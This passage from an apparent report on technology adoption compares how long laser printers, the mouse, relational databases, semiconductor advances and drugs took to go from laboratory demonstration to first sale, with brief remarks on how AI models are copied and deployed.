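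Laser printers for ordinary offices had to wait for cheaper parts. The scanner in the 9700 cost about $5,000 to make. In 1997 Starkweather showed an audience a complete scanner that cost $38, taken from an eight-page-a-minute printer. It was cheaper partly because its small diode laser could switch on and off directly and needed no modulator. In 1982 Canon simplified maintenance by putting the parts that needed the most servicing into a cartridge that customers could replace themselves. Hewlett-Packard's LaserJet came out in 1984, 13 years after the prototype, and sold more than 250,000 units in its first year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers*. Laser printing also made money without the LaserJet, since the 9700 went on to bring Xerox more than $1 billion a year.

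### The mouse and the graphical interface

William English and Doug Engelbart built the first mouse in about 1965, according to *The Long Nose of Innovation* (2008), an essay by the Microsoft researcher Buxton. In 1968 Engelbart publicly demonstrated a graphical interface. Over an hour and a half he showed windows on a screen, links between documents, shared word processing and a live video conference (42courses, *The Mother of All Demos*).

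An interface like this needs a computer that can store a value for every dot on its screen. PARC adopted the mouse in about 1973 for the Alto, a research computer whose screen image took up 64 kilobytes. That was a quarter of the memory in even a deluxe Alto, and Starkweather remembered colleagues criticizing the computer scientist Alan Kay for wasting memory.

The mouse was also expensive. A version of PARC's mouse went on sale in the late 1970s for $400, plus $300 for the electronics to connect it, and few people bought one, according to Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Mouse*. In 1980 a Pittsburgh company, 3 Rivers Systems, released the PERQ-1, which Buxton believes was the first computer on the market to use a mouse. Xerox followed with the Star in 1981.

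Apple's engineers worked with a new design firm, Hovey-Kelley, to turn the mouse from an expensive, unreliable laboratory device into one that was cheap, sturdy and easy to assemble, according to Stanford University's *The Macintosh Mouse*. Some of Apple's knowledge came directly from PARC through Larry Tesler, who had worked on the desktop design there. He moved to Apple and helped create the pull-down menus and one-button mouse of the Lisa computer, according to *Designing Interactions*. The Macintosh, released in January 1984, used both and introduced the mouse to the general public.

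Customers also needed a computer to attach it to. Personal computers became a billion-dollar industry only in the mid-1980s, according to Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin.

The mouse took 12 to 14 years to reach its first sale and about 19 to reach the Macintosh. By Buxton's account, it became ubiquitous only when Windows 95 came out, after 30 years.

### The relational database

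Programmers using early databases had to know how the records were linked and move through them one at a time. In 1970 Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM, proposed the relational model, in which users describe the data they want in a simple language and the program works out how to find it. Codd's paper was only a proposal, so the demonstration dates from 1974, when IBM's System R project and the Ingres project at the University of California, Berkeley, had early prototypes.

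The components for a relational database already existed, but IBM was selling a different database, IMS. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that IBM responded to outside researchers' interest in Codd's paper by declaring IMS its sole strategic product, which exposed Codd to the criticism that his work went against company goals. Investors feared that IBM would crush any small database company, according to The Register's *Codd almighty! How IBM cracked System R* (2013), and the Berkeley group did not start its company until 1980.

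IBM's rivals released relational databases before it did. The computer maker Honeywell released one in June 1976, which *Multics Relational Data Store (MRDS)*, a short history of the product, describes as probably the first from a major vendor. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, learned about SQL, IBM's query language, from the System R team's publications, and Oracle had a SQL product on the market in 1979. IBM followed with SQL/DS in 1980, according to the National Research Council. That date may be a year early, because the council also dates Codd's Turing Award to 1980, while IBM's *The relational database* dates the award to 1981.

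Honeywell's product came two years after the prototypes and six years after Codd's paper. The council considers 1980 the landmark year for sales, six years after the prototypes and ten after the paper. Smaller companies were also doing very well that year with their second generation of relational products.

### Two lags for each product

| Technology | Demonstration | First sale | Lag, years | Product that sold widely | Years from demonstration |
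|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerography | 1938 | Model A, 1949 | 11 | Xerox 914, 1959 or 1960 | 21 or 22 |
| Laser printer | 1971 | Xerox 9700, 1977 | 6 | HP LaserJet, 1984 | 13 |
| Mouse | about 1965 | PARC version, late 1970s | 12 to 14 | Macintosh, 1984 | about 19 |
| Graphical interface | 1968 | PERQ-1 or Star, 1980 or 1981 | 12 or 13 | Macintosh, 1984 | 16 |
| Relational database | 1974 | Honeywell, 1976 | 2 | Several products, 1980 | 6 |

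A widely sold product came 3 to 11 years after the first sale. Xerography and the laser printer took about twice as long to get from the laboratory to a widely sold product as to a first sale. The database got to market fastest, and it was the only one that needed no new hardware.

### Does an idea need twenty years?

Buxton calls the long, quiet period before people notice an innovation its "long nose". He argues that most of the work goes into refining an idea after it first appears, so any technology that will matter in the next ten years must already be at least ten years old. Besides the mouse, his evidence is a report that his colleague Butler Lampson presented to the National Research Council in 2003. The report traced technologies such as time-sharing, local networks and relational databases from inception until each was a billion-dollar industry. Buxton found that this typically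 took twenty years and that thirty was not unusual.

That describes well how long industries take to grow large, but it is a poor estimate of the time to market. The mouse, for example, was on sale about halfway through its thirty years. Buxton's definition also changed. *S&T policy and the Long Nose* (Buxton, 2010) defines the twenty years as the time a company needs to go from nothing to $1 billion in revenue.

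The National Research Council has published charts of this kind since 1995. People call them "tire tracks" charts because each field appears as parallel lines for university research, industry research, products and, eventually, a billion-dollar market. The 1995 edition concluded that at least 10 years, and more often 15, pass between the first research on a major idea and commercial success. The council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) gives the same range, but a few pages later measures the time to a successful market "in decades". For example, serious work on speech recognition began in the early 1970s, and a successful product for continuous speech on personal computers came in 1997. In *The IT Innovation Ecosystem*, Lazowska (2004), who teaches computer science at the University of Washington, reads the 2003 chart as showing 10 to 15 years from idea to billion-dollar industry.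 Buxton arrived at 20 years from much the same material, so neither figure is precise.

The charts show only successes, which the council picked as illustrations. They also support an argument for public research funding, and people used the original chart in presentations to Congress. Long incubation helps that argument, much as slow innovation helped Klein's case for long patents. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), the latest of these reports, is more careful. It finds that the time from research to commercial impact varies widely and is hard to predict, and that ideas can sometimes spread quickly when funding is available. One reason it gives for ideas taking decades is that components need time to get cheaper.

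Products can be developed quickly when nothing they need is missing, as the video recorder was in six years. DART, a program that the US military used to plan the movement of its forces during the Gulf War, took even less time. Lazowska reports that its developers built and deployed it in ten weeks, and that it made the analysis of plans 20 times faster. They took the search and scheduling methods and the interface from a commercial program for airlines, and they had a customer who needed the program immediately.

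DART's ten weeks give an idea of how little time the last step needs once the parts, the buyer and the builder are in place. They are not a lab-to-market lag, because the military didn't buy a product on an open market and the underlying methods came from about three decades of government-funded AI research.

### What outsiders could see

For most of these years, anyone interested could find out about these technologies. Carlson's patent came out in 1942, and Haloid's head of research discovered xerography through a 1944 article in *Radio News*. Haloid and Battelle demonstrated the process to the Optical Society of America in Detroit in October 1948, eleven years before the 914. The National Research Council of Canada had copied the mouse by 1968 with help from the mouse's inventors. Codd published in the open literature, and the Berkeley group distributed about 1,000 copies of the Ingres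 code, so other programmers could try and modify a relational database before they could buy one from IBM.

The 2003 council report gives a general reason for this openness. Researchers tend to publish the results of long-term work, so they are well known before anyone turns them into a product, whereas a company can develop a product "under wraps".

People who saw a technology early sometimes missed its importance. Myers writes that the audience in Detroit found xerography novel but could not see its value. The council's 1995 chart left out the World Wide Web, though it was already growing very fast.

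Of these technologies, the laser printer was the one outsiders saw least before it went on sale. PARC's staff used one for their daily work from 1973 and printed more than four million pages on it in about a year and a half. Starkweather recalled that most of the early visitors were Xerox executives. Xerox later built 35 simpler machines for selected users. Its commercial laser printer, the 9700, went on sale in 1977, about four years after the staff started using theirs.

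## Semiconductors: the time taken by manufacturing

A chipmaker has to get almost every transistor right in the factory, because it can't replace a bad one inside a chip the way Xerox could replace the lasers that failed in its early printers. Learning to do this has often taken years after the first device worked in a laboratory.

### Yield

A factory makes many copies of a chip at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts them apart. Yield is the fraction of those chips that work. The university lecturer Tahoori (2019), in *Quality Models and Yield Analysis*, gives the cost of a chip as

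cost of a chip = cost of making and testing a wafer ÷ (yield × number of chips on the wafer)

so halving the yield doubles the cost.

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects, such as specks of dust, land on the wafer at random and that any single defect ruins a chip. If *D* is the average number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the chip, the average chip has *D* × *A* defects. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, then gives the probability that a chip has none:

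yield = exp(−*D* × *A*)

In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, a factory makes chips 5 mm square with a yield of 80%, which implies 0.89 defects per square centimeter. Suppose the same factory makes an 800 mm² chip, the size of the test case in *CATCH* (2025), a model of chip costs. The large chip has 32 times the area, so it works only if 32 patches the size of the small chip are all free of defects. The chance of that is 0.8³², or about 1 in 1,260.

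| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 25 mm² chip | Yield of an 800 mm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 80% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 45% |

If a wafer has room for 70 large chips, the factory with 0.89 defects per square centimeter must process 18 wafers, on average, to get one working chip. A factory with 0.1 defects per square centimeter gets about 31 working chips from every wafer. Both could show a working large chip at a conference, but only the second could sell one at a reasonable price. The lower defect rate is realistic for a mature process. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses it for the 5-nanometer process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms.

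This formula is often too pessimistic because defects cluster, as *Test Yield Models* explains, and a second defect does no harm on a chip that is already dead. A common correction is

yield = (1 + *D* × *A* ÷ α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means more clustering. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors. With α = 2, the factory that gets 80% of its small chips right gets about 4% of its large ones right. That is fifty times better than the simple formula predicts and still a poor business.

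Designers can also make a chip that tolerates defects. The AI chip from the American company Cerebras takes up most of a wafer, so at 0.1 defects per square centimeter it has about 46 defects. The company can still sell it because the chip consists of very small cores and engineers can disable the bad ones, which wastes about 2 mm² of silicon.

A factory has to produce chips to reduce their defects. TSMC's charts, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, show defects falling as each process matures. The company says this decline depends mainly on how many chips it makes and how many different designs. Larger volumes expose problems sooner, so engineers can't find and fix them all in the laboratory beforehand.

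### The transistor and the MOS transistor

Bell Telephone Laboratories demonstrated the transistor at the end of 1947. The first American consumer product to contain one came five years later, in 1952, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. It was a $229.50 Sonotone hearing aid that still had two vacuum tubes alongside its single transistor.

The week after the hearing aid went on sale, *Time* reported that transistors were "hard to manufacture" and that the military wanted many of them. Between the demonstration and the sale, engineers had developed a sturdier type, the junction transistor, and a method for purifying the material. The museum timeline *IC at Fifty* dates the purification method to 1951. Transistors still cost much more than tubes, so they sold first to buyers who would pay extra for small size and low power use. An all-transistor hearing aid followed in 1953.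 The first transistor radio in American stores, the Regency TR-1, came out in October 1954 at $49.95 and sold more than 100,000 units.

Even then, moisture from the wearer's body ruined the germanium transistors in hearing aids within weeks, according to Hearing Health Matters' *How Hearing Aid Technology Has Evolved in Society, and Why*. Texas Instruments introduced a silicon transistor in 1954 and used the hearing-aid market to improve its mass production.

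Nearly all chips today use a different device, the MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistor. A voltage on a metal plate, separated from the silicon by a thin layer of oxide, switches a current just below the silicon's surface. M. M. Atalla and Dawon Kahng at Bell Labs got one working in 1959 and described it at a conference in 1960. The company dropped it because it was slow and met no pressing need of the telephone system, according to the Computer History Museum's *1960*. Three other firms, Fairchild, RCA and General Microelectronics, began selling MOS transistors in 1964, again five years after the first working device.

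But those first products came well before anyone could make the devices reliably. General Microelectronics designed a set of MOS chips for an electronic calculator, and the project failed because the manufacturing process was immature. According to *13 Sextillion & Counting* (Laws, 2018), the failure doomed the company and delayed MOS technology for several years. Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild, later recalled that "it was easy to make a device that worked" but that his engineers could not make one with stable characteristics. Nobody understood what was happening where the silicon met the oxide. Fairchild's researchers worked on the problem from 1963 to 1966, and MOS chips became mainstream only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the demonstration.

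### Flash memory

Flash memory keeps its contents without power and can be erased electrically in large blocks. Fujio Masuoka of Toshiba announced it at a conference in December 1984, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Flash memory released (Toshiba)*. IEEE Spectrum's *NAND Flash Memory* dates the release of Intel's 256-kilobit flash chip to 1988, while *Pioneers of Semiconductor Non-Volatile Memory (NVM)* (Laws, 2020) dates it to 1987. The lag from announcement to Intel's product was therefore three or four years.

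Toshiba did not turn Masuoka's 1984 cell into a product. IEEE Spectrum's explanation is that his bosses told him to drop the idea, while Laws's is that the manufacturing process needed three layers of silicon and was difficult to run. Both may be right, since a difficult process gives managers a reason to reject an idea.

Intel's engineers took an easier route by adding electrical erasing to a type of memory cell that Intel already made, so that a standard process could produce it. They had working chips in 1986 and a product one or two years later. Intel's success persuaded Toshiba to approve Masuoka's second design, NAND flash, which held more data but was harder to make. According to IEEE Spectrum, NAND flash reached the market in 1989.

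### The FinFET

As transistors shrink, they become harder to switch off completely, and current leaks through. A FinFET reduces this leakage by raising the channel that carries the current into a thin fin and wrapping the gate, which controls the current, around three sides of it. Researchers at Hitachi demonstrated the concept in 1989, according to the IEEE, a professional association for engineers.

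The version that led to products started in 1996, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, requested transistors smaller than 25 nanometers. Chip companies were then making them at 250. Chenming Hu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a working FinFET in 1999. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), Hu recalls telling chipmakers that production was about ten years away. Intel announced in May 2011 that it would mass-produce its version, and its 22-nanometer processors went on sale in 2012. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* dates the proposal to 1998, which makes the lag to 2012 14 years, or 23 counting from Hitachi's device.

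One obstacle was making the fin, which has to be only a third to a half as wide as the gate is long. The printing equipment of the time could not directly draw anything that thin. Engineers learned to coat the sides of a printed line, remove the line, and use the remaining thin walls as a stencil. All the fins also had to be the same height and width. Hu thought that fitting circuit designs to the new transistor was probably a bigger limitation.

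Manufacturing accounts for only part of the 14 years. Hu's group was solving a problem that chipmakers would not face until their transistors had shrunk about tenfold, and until then flat transistors were good enough and cheaper to keep making. A technology that researchers develop far ahead of need will take a long time to reach the market even if nothing goes wrong.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

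Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto wafers, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb it, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, printed a pattern of lines with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in 1985 and reported it in 1986. Kinoshita (2005) writes in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* that his listeners "tended to regard the whole thing as a big fish story". The first phones with chips made by EUV came out in 2019, 34 years after he printed the pattern. The lag is shorter if the machine counts as the product, since the Dutch company ASML shipped a pre-production model to Samsung in 2010 and its first production model in 2013.

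Kinoshita describes the mirrors as one of the biggest problems. Around 1990 the best makers could shape the right kind of curved mirror to within about 8 nanometers, but a practical machine needed 0.5 nanometers or better. They reached 0.3 in 2000. The light source took longer. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, so at most about 12% is left after six mirrors, and a weaker source makes the machine slower. In 2005 sources produced about 10 watts, while Kinoshita put the requirement at 115 watts for a machine that could print 100 wafers an hour.

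*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, reports that engineers got more light by using a laser to hit 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, twice each. They eventually reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers then had to adapt their materials and design software to the new machines. Jos Benschop, the head of ASML's EUV program, had predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted he was 13 years late.

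A lack of urgency contributed to this delay too, because engineers kept finding ways to print finer patterns with the older light, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). But people who badly wanted EUV still missed their target dates repeatedly, whereas the FinFET arrived about when Hu said it would. By 2005 one conference speaker was predicting that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". EUV is the clearest of the five cases of a delay from manufacturing, because a machine that printed correct patterns too slowly was still useless to a factory.

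| Technology | Demonstration | First sale | Lag, years | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1947 | Hearing aid, 1952 | 5 | Hard to make, costly |
| MOS transistor | 1959 | Separate transistors, 1964 | 5 | No need at Bell Labs, unstable devices |
| Flash memory | 1984 | Intel chip, 1987 or 1988 | 3 or 4 | Difficult process at Toshiba |
| FinFET | 1989 or 1998 | Intel processor, 2012 | 23 or 14 | Thin, uniform fins; circuit design; older transistors still good enough |
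| EUV lithography | 1985 | Phone with EUV-made chip, 2019 | 34 | Mirrors, light source, chipmakers' own preparation |

### New generations of a known process

While the FinFET and EUV took decades to reach the market, chipmakers introduced a new manufacturing process about every two years. Intel started production of its 90-nanometer generation in 2003 and of newer generations in 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2011 (Bohr and Mistry, 2011, *Intel's Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology*).

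That two-year interval between products doesn't measure how long each took to develop, because a company works on several generations at once. Intel first showed 22-nanometer memory test chips in September 2009 and sold 22-nanometer processors in 2012, a lag of two to three years. The same processors contained the FinFET, whose lag was 14 or 23 years, so the answer for one chip depends on whether the question is about the transistor or the generation.

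New generations come faster because the company already has most of what it needs, including factories, trained staff, suppliers, and years of records on what causes defects. Intel also moved each new process from development to its factories under a policy it called "Copy Exactly!". The timing of Intel's flash memory, which was made with a standard process, was more like that of a new generation than an invention.

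The time between chip generations has grown. In 2011 Intel expected to start producing 14-nanometer chips in 2013 and 10-nanometer chips in 2015, but the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the announcements of those processes to 2014 and 2017. Gwennap reports in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* that TSMC aims for two years between generations but expected its 3-nanometer chips three years after its 5-nanometer ones.

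### Gate-all-around transistors and what comes next

The latest transistor to reach volume production is the gate-all-around type, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides. Toshiba made one in 1988, according to Wikipedia's *List of semiconductor scale examples*. IBM revealed its nanosheet version, with the channel in thin stacked sheets, in 2014, and it took more than ten years to become a product, according to TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET*. TSMC began volume production of its nanosheet process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. IBM had made test chips in 2021, so even at that stage volume production was about four years away.

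Samsung began using gate-all-around transistors in 2022, before TSMC, but yield problems delayed its high-volume chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor*. SemiAnalysis later reported that the early output consisted of a bitcoin-mining chip, made in small numbers, and a watch chip smaller than 20 mm². A company would start with chips that small because they have higher yields. At 1 defect per square centimeter, the simple formula gives a 20 mm² chip a yield of 82% and an 800 mm² chip a yield of 0.03%. The lag from IBM's 2014 device is about eight years if measured to Samsung's first chips and eleven if measured to TSMC's volume production.

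Being first didn't give Samsung a lasting lead. Liang and Hsiao report in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* that weaker yields at Intel and Samsung have left TSMC as the only outside supplier of 2-nanometer chips.

Two successor designs are not yet in production. The Belgian research institute imec introduced the forksheet transistor in 2017. In 2025 it redesigned the device because of doubts about making it in high volume, and it expects to use the new layout from its 1-nanometer generation, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). Imec's 2026 roadmap puts that generation around 2030 or 2031, at least 13 years after the forksheet was introduced. The French laboratory CEA-Leti proposed the CFET, which stacks two transistors on top of each other, in about 2006. After 20 years it is still not in production, and the roadmap places it in a later generation than the forksheet. A study of finished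 products would leave out both designs because of right truncation.

These cases give no evidence that new kinds of transistor are reaching the market faster. Gate-all-around transistors took about as long to get there from IBM's 2014 device as FinFETs did from Berkeley's. But there are only a few cases, and their start dates are as debatable as the battery's.

### Copying a model and running it

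A trained AI model is a file of numbers that can be copied exactly, so a company with one working model can make a thousand without improving a manufacturing yield. Training runs can fail, but only one has to succeed. AI companies therefore skip the years that chipmakers spend turning a working device into millions of reliable ones, which is one reason they can release new models so often.

Running the copies does require chips, and their supply can grow only as fast as factories expand production. All of the most advanced AI chips depend on EUV, according to VerWey. In 2022 ASML was trying to raise its output from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, and Hofman reports that the main difficulty was getting its suppliers to expand. According to New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* (2026), TSMC plans to open five new plants in 2026 to meet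 demand for AI and expects its 2-nanometer capacity to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it.

A shortage of chips mainly slows the spread of a finished model. It doesn't have to delay the first sale, because the company can start with a few customers, charge a high price or limit how much each customer uses. Chips that run the model for customers are also unavailable for the company's own research.

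## Pharmaceuticals: the time taken by required proof

A chipmaker can sell a new processor once it can make enough good ones, but a drug company must also give a government agency evidence that its product is safe and effective. In the United States, that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Collecting the evidence usually takes more than eight years after a compound first works in the laboratory.

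### The steps and who controls them

A company first makes a compound and tests it in cells and animals. For drugs that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007, Joseph DiMasi's group at Tufts University found that an average of 31 months passed between making the compound and first giving it to a person.

Before testing a drug in humans in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application with its animal data, manufacturing methods and trial plan. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold", which delays or suspends the trial. Once the application takes effect, the trial can begin without a letter of approval.

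Under the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for its staff, reviewers must decide within those 30 days whether there are grounds for a hold, and they normally raise their concerns with the company first. Only a division director can impose or lift a hold. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has another 30 days to reply. The wait can be this short because reviewers only have to judge whether the trial is safe enough to start, not whether the drug works. People have proposed similar waits for new AI models.

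Phase 1 trials test doses and safety, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The company then applies for permission to sell the drug, and this time it must wait for approval.

The trial and review durations in the table below are averages for 2011 to 2020, from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

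| Step | Typical duration | Who controls the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Making the compound, cell and animal tests | 31 months | Company |
| Wait after applying to begin trials | 30 days | FDA |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Company, hospitals and their ethics boards |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Same |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Same |
| Review of the application to sell | 1.3 years | FDA |

The FDA's own steps, the 30-day wait and the review, take up about an eighth of the time a typical drug spends in trials and review. The median review of new drugs approved in 2024 took 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Reviews are also fairly predictable. The agency met its deadlines 96% of the time in 2025, according to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*.

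Companies and hospitals account for more of the delay than the FDA's 30-day wait. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), agency official Karim Mikhail writes that phase 1 trials take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. After the 30 days, a trial still needs approval from an ethics board, contracts with hospitals, and patients. Companies also send the FDA more data than it needs because they fear a hold. In September 2026 the FDA began accepting applications for a pilot program in which reviewers read parts of a trial application as they become ready. The 30-day wait remains, but the agency hopes to find problems before it starts.

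The FDA still has a large influence on trials because it decides how much evidence is enough. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) estimated the effect of several FDA programs, controlling for the others. Accelerated approval, which lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease on an early sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumor, was associated with trials and review that together were about three years shorter. Priority review, which only speeds up the agency's review, shortened that stage by 103 days but had no detectable effect on the total. Changing the evidence required therefore probably matters much more than reviewing it faster, although drugs that qualify for accelerated approval may also differ in other ways.

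The advantage may also have faded. American drugs approved between May 2021 and 2024 took 9.35 years from first human trial to insurance coverage if they used any fast-track program and 9.22 years if they didn't (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets*). That comparison combines accelerated approval with priority review and other programs, so it doesn't directly contradict the three-year estimate.

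### How long it takes, and counting from when

Drug development is the one field in this comparison where researchers can follow failures as well as successes, because companies must register a drug with a regulator before testing it in people. DiMasi's group followed all 1,442 drugs that the 50 largest companies had invented themselves and first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. By the end of 2013, regulators had approved 103, companies had abandoned 1,157, and 182 were still in progress. Allowing for those still in progress, the group estimated that about 12% of the 1,442 would eventually reach the market.

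For the drugs in that study, the time from the first human trial to approval averaged 8.1 years. The group's earlier studies, reviewed in Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, gave averages of 8.2 years in 1991 and 7.5 years in 2003. Companies already overlap the trial phases. In the group's latest data, the three phases averaged 33, 38 and 45 months, or 116 in total, but companies applied for approval 81 months after phase 1 began.

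Brown and colleagues calculated the time for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The median was 8.3 years and stayed stable over the decade. The fastest was osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, at 984 days. The second fastest, a cystic fibrosis drug from Vertex, took 1,043 days. It was Vertex's fourth drug for the disease, and the first three had each taken more than 2,000 days. Experience therefore shortened the work, much as it does with new generations of chips.

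More recent data give no sign that the lag is shrinking. Hediger and colleagues studied 519 drugs approved in the United States from 2014 to 2024, according to AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026). The median time from first human trial to insurance coverage was 9.0 years at the start of that period and 9.35 at the end. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, counted 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). IQVIA's figures vary too much from year to year to establish a trend, but the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) attributes part of the latest increase to the gaps between trials, which grew by three months.

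All these figures start from the first human trial, after the company has shown that the compound works in the laboratory. Adding the 31 months of earlier work brings the average time from laboratory to market to about 10.7 years. Morris and colleagues list another estimate, by Sternitzke, of 11.5 years from chemical synthesis to FDA approval.

People in medicine more often quote 17 years, as the time research takes to reach patients. Morris and colleagues traced the number to three sources that measured different things:

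- **Balas and Bohen** added up the results of separate studies of separate stages, from original research to use in practice. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and taking the range into account makes the total anywhere from 17 to 23.
- **Grant and colleagues** started from recent papers on the care of newborn babies and followed citations back through four generations of research. This took between 13 and 21 years, depending on the treatment.
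- **Wratschko** estimated the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. In the review's table, 17 years is the top of that range and the mean is 12.

The agreement between them is therefore a coincidence. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable.

Studies that start from the underlying science give much longer times. In 2008 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues examined medical treatments with clinical papers from 1990 to 2004 that had each been cited more than 1,000 times. The median time from the first publication describing a treatment to its highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44 years. Those treatments were all famous successes. The group's earlier study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, instead followed 101 laboratory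 findings from 1979 to 1983 whose discoverers had claimed that they were medically promising. About twenty years later, five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of the five widely.

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, measured how mature the science was when drug companies began to use it. For each drug approved from 2010 to 2014, they counted the papers published over time on its target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the count, then dated the field's start to the point where growth sped up most and its maturity to the point where growth slowed most. The method worked for 102 of the 138 drugs.

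The median field started in 1974, took 25 years to mature, and produced an approved drug after 36 years. No drug in the sample won approval before its field had matured. Drugs that entered trials before that point spent an average of 11.5 years in development, compared with 8.5 for those that entered afterward. McNamee and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove immature science causes delay, and they don't know how many drugs failed because the science was immature. Their start date is also much earlier than a demonstration, falling an average of 12 years before the publication that another study chose as the starting point for many of the same drugs.

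| Study | Start event | End event | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi's group, three studies | First human trial | Approval | 8.2, 7.5 and 8.1 (means) |
| Brown and colleagues | First human trial | Approval | 8.3 (median) |
| Hediger and colleagues | First human trial | Insurance coverage | 9.3 (median) |
| Sternitzke | Synthesis of the compound | Approval | 11.5 |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2008 | First description | Highly cited clinical paper | 24 (median) |
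| McNamee and colleagues | Rapid growth of research on the target | Approval | 36 (median) |

The 11.5-year period best matches the lab-to-market lag, and it is longer than Enos's median of 8 years for products of all kinds.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Britain authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2, and the FDA did so on December 11, eleven months after the sequence was published. Vaccines usually take more than ten years, and about 90% of candidates fail, according to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, a spring 2020 commentary by Hanney, Wooding and colleagues.

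The first saving was to do steps at the same time that companies usually do one after another.

| Step | Usual order | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Largely before phase 1 | Some continued during phase 1 |
| Trial phases | Company studies the results of one before paying for the next | Pfizer and BioNTech ran phases 2 and 3 as a single trial |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After good trial results | During the trials |
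| Regulatory review | After the complete application arrives | Regulators read data as they came in |

Companies usually avoid this because most candidates fail and the money spent early on them is wasted. In 2020 governments and charities took over much of that risk, and governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Some individual steps also went faster. An Australian laboratory that ran animal tests for two of the vaccine teams reported finishing in a couple of months work that normally took one to two years.

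The main trial was as large as usual, with about 43,000 participants, but it finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease. A vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants fall ill, and the wait is roughly

months needed = cases needed ÷ (people given a placebo × share of them who fall ill each month)

A trial that needs 160 cases and has 20,000 people on placebo takes two months if 0.4% of them fall ill each month, but twenty months if the disease is ten times rarer. Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial began on July 27, 2020, and had 170 cases by mid-November, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases.

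The second saving came from work done before 2020. The vaccine consisted of messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, wrapped in tiny particles of fat. In 1990 researchers at the University of Wisconsin showed that mouse muscle injected with messenger RNA makes the protein that the RNA encodes. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found how to alter the RNA so that it provoked less inflammation. The FDA approved a different RNA drug in similar fat particles in 2018. By 2017 scientists working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Also in 2017, governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to fund work on future epidemics, including an unknown "Disease X".

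The lag is therefore eleven months if counted from the virus's sequence and thirty years if counted from the mouse experiment. The eleven months cover adapting a known method to a new virus. Intel's 22-nanometer chip similarly had a short lag as a new generation of chip and a long one as a new kind of transistor.

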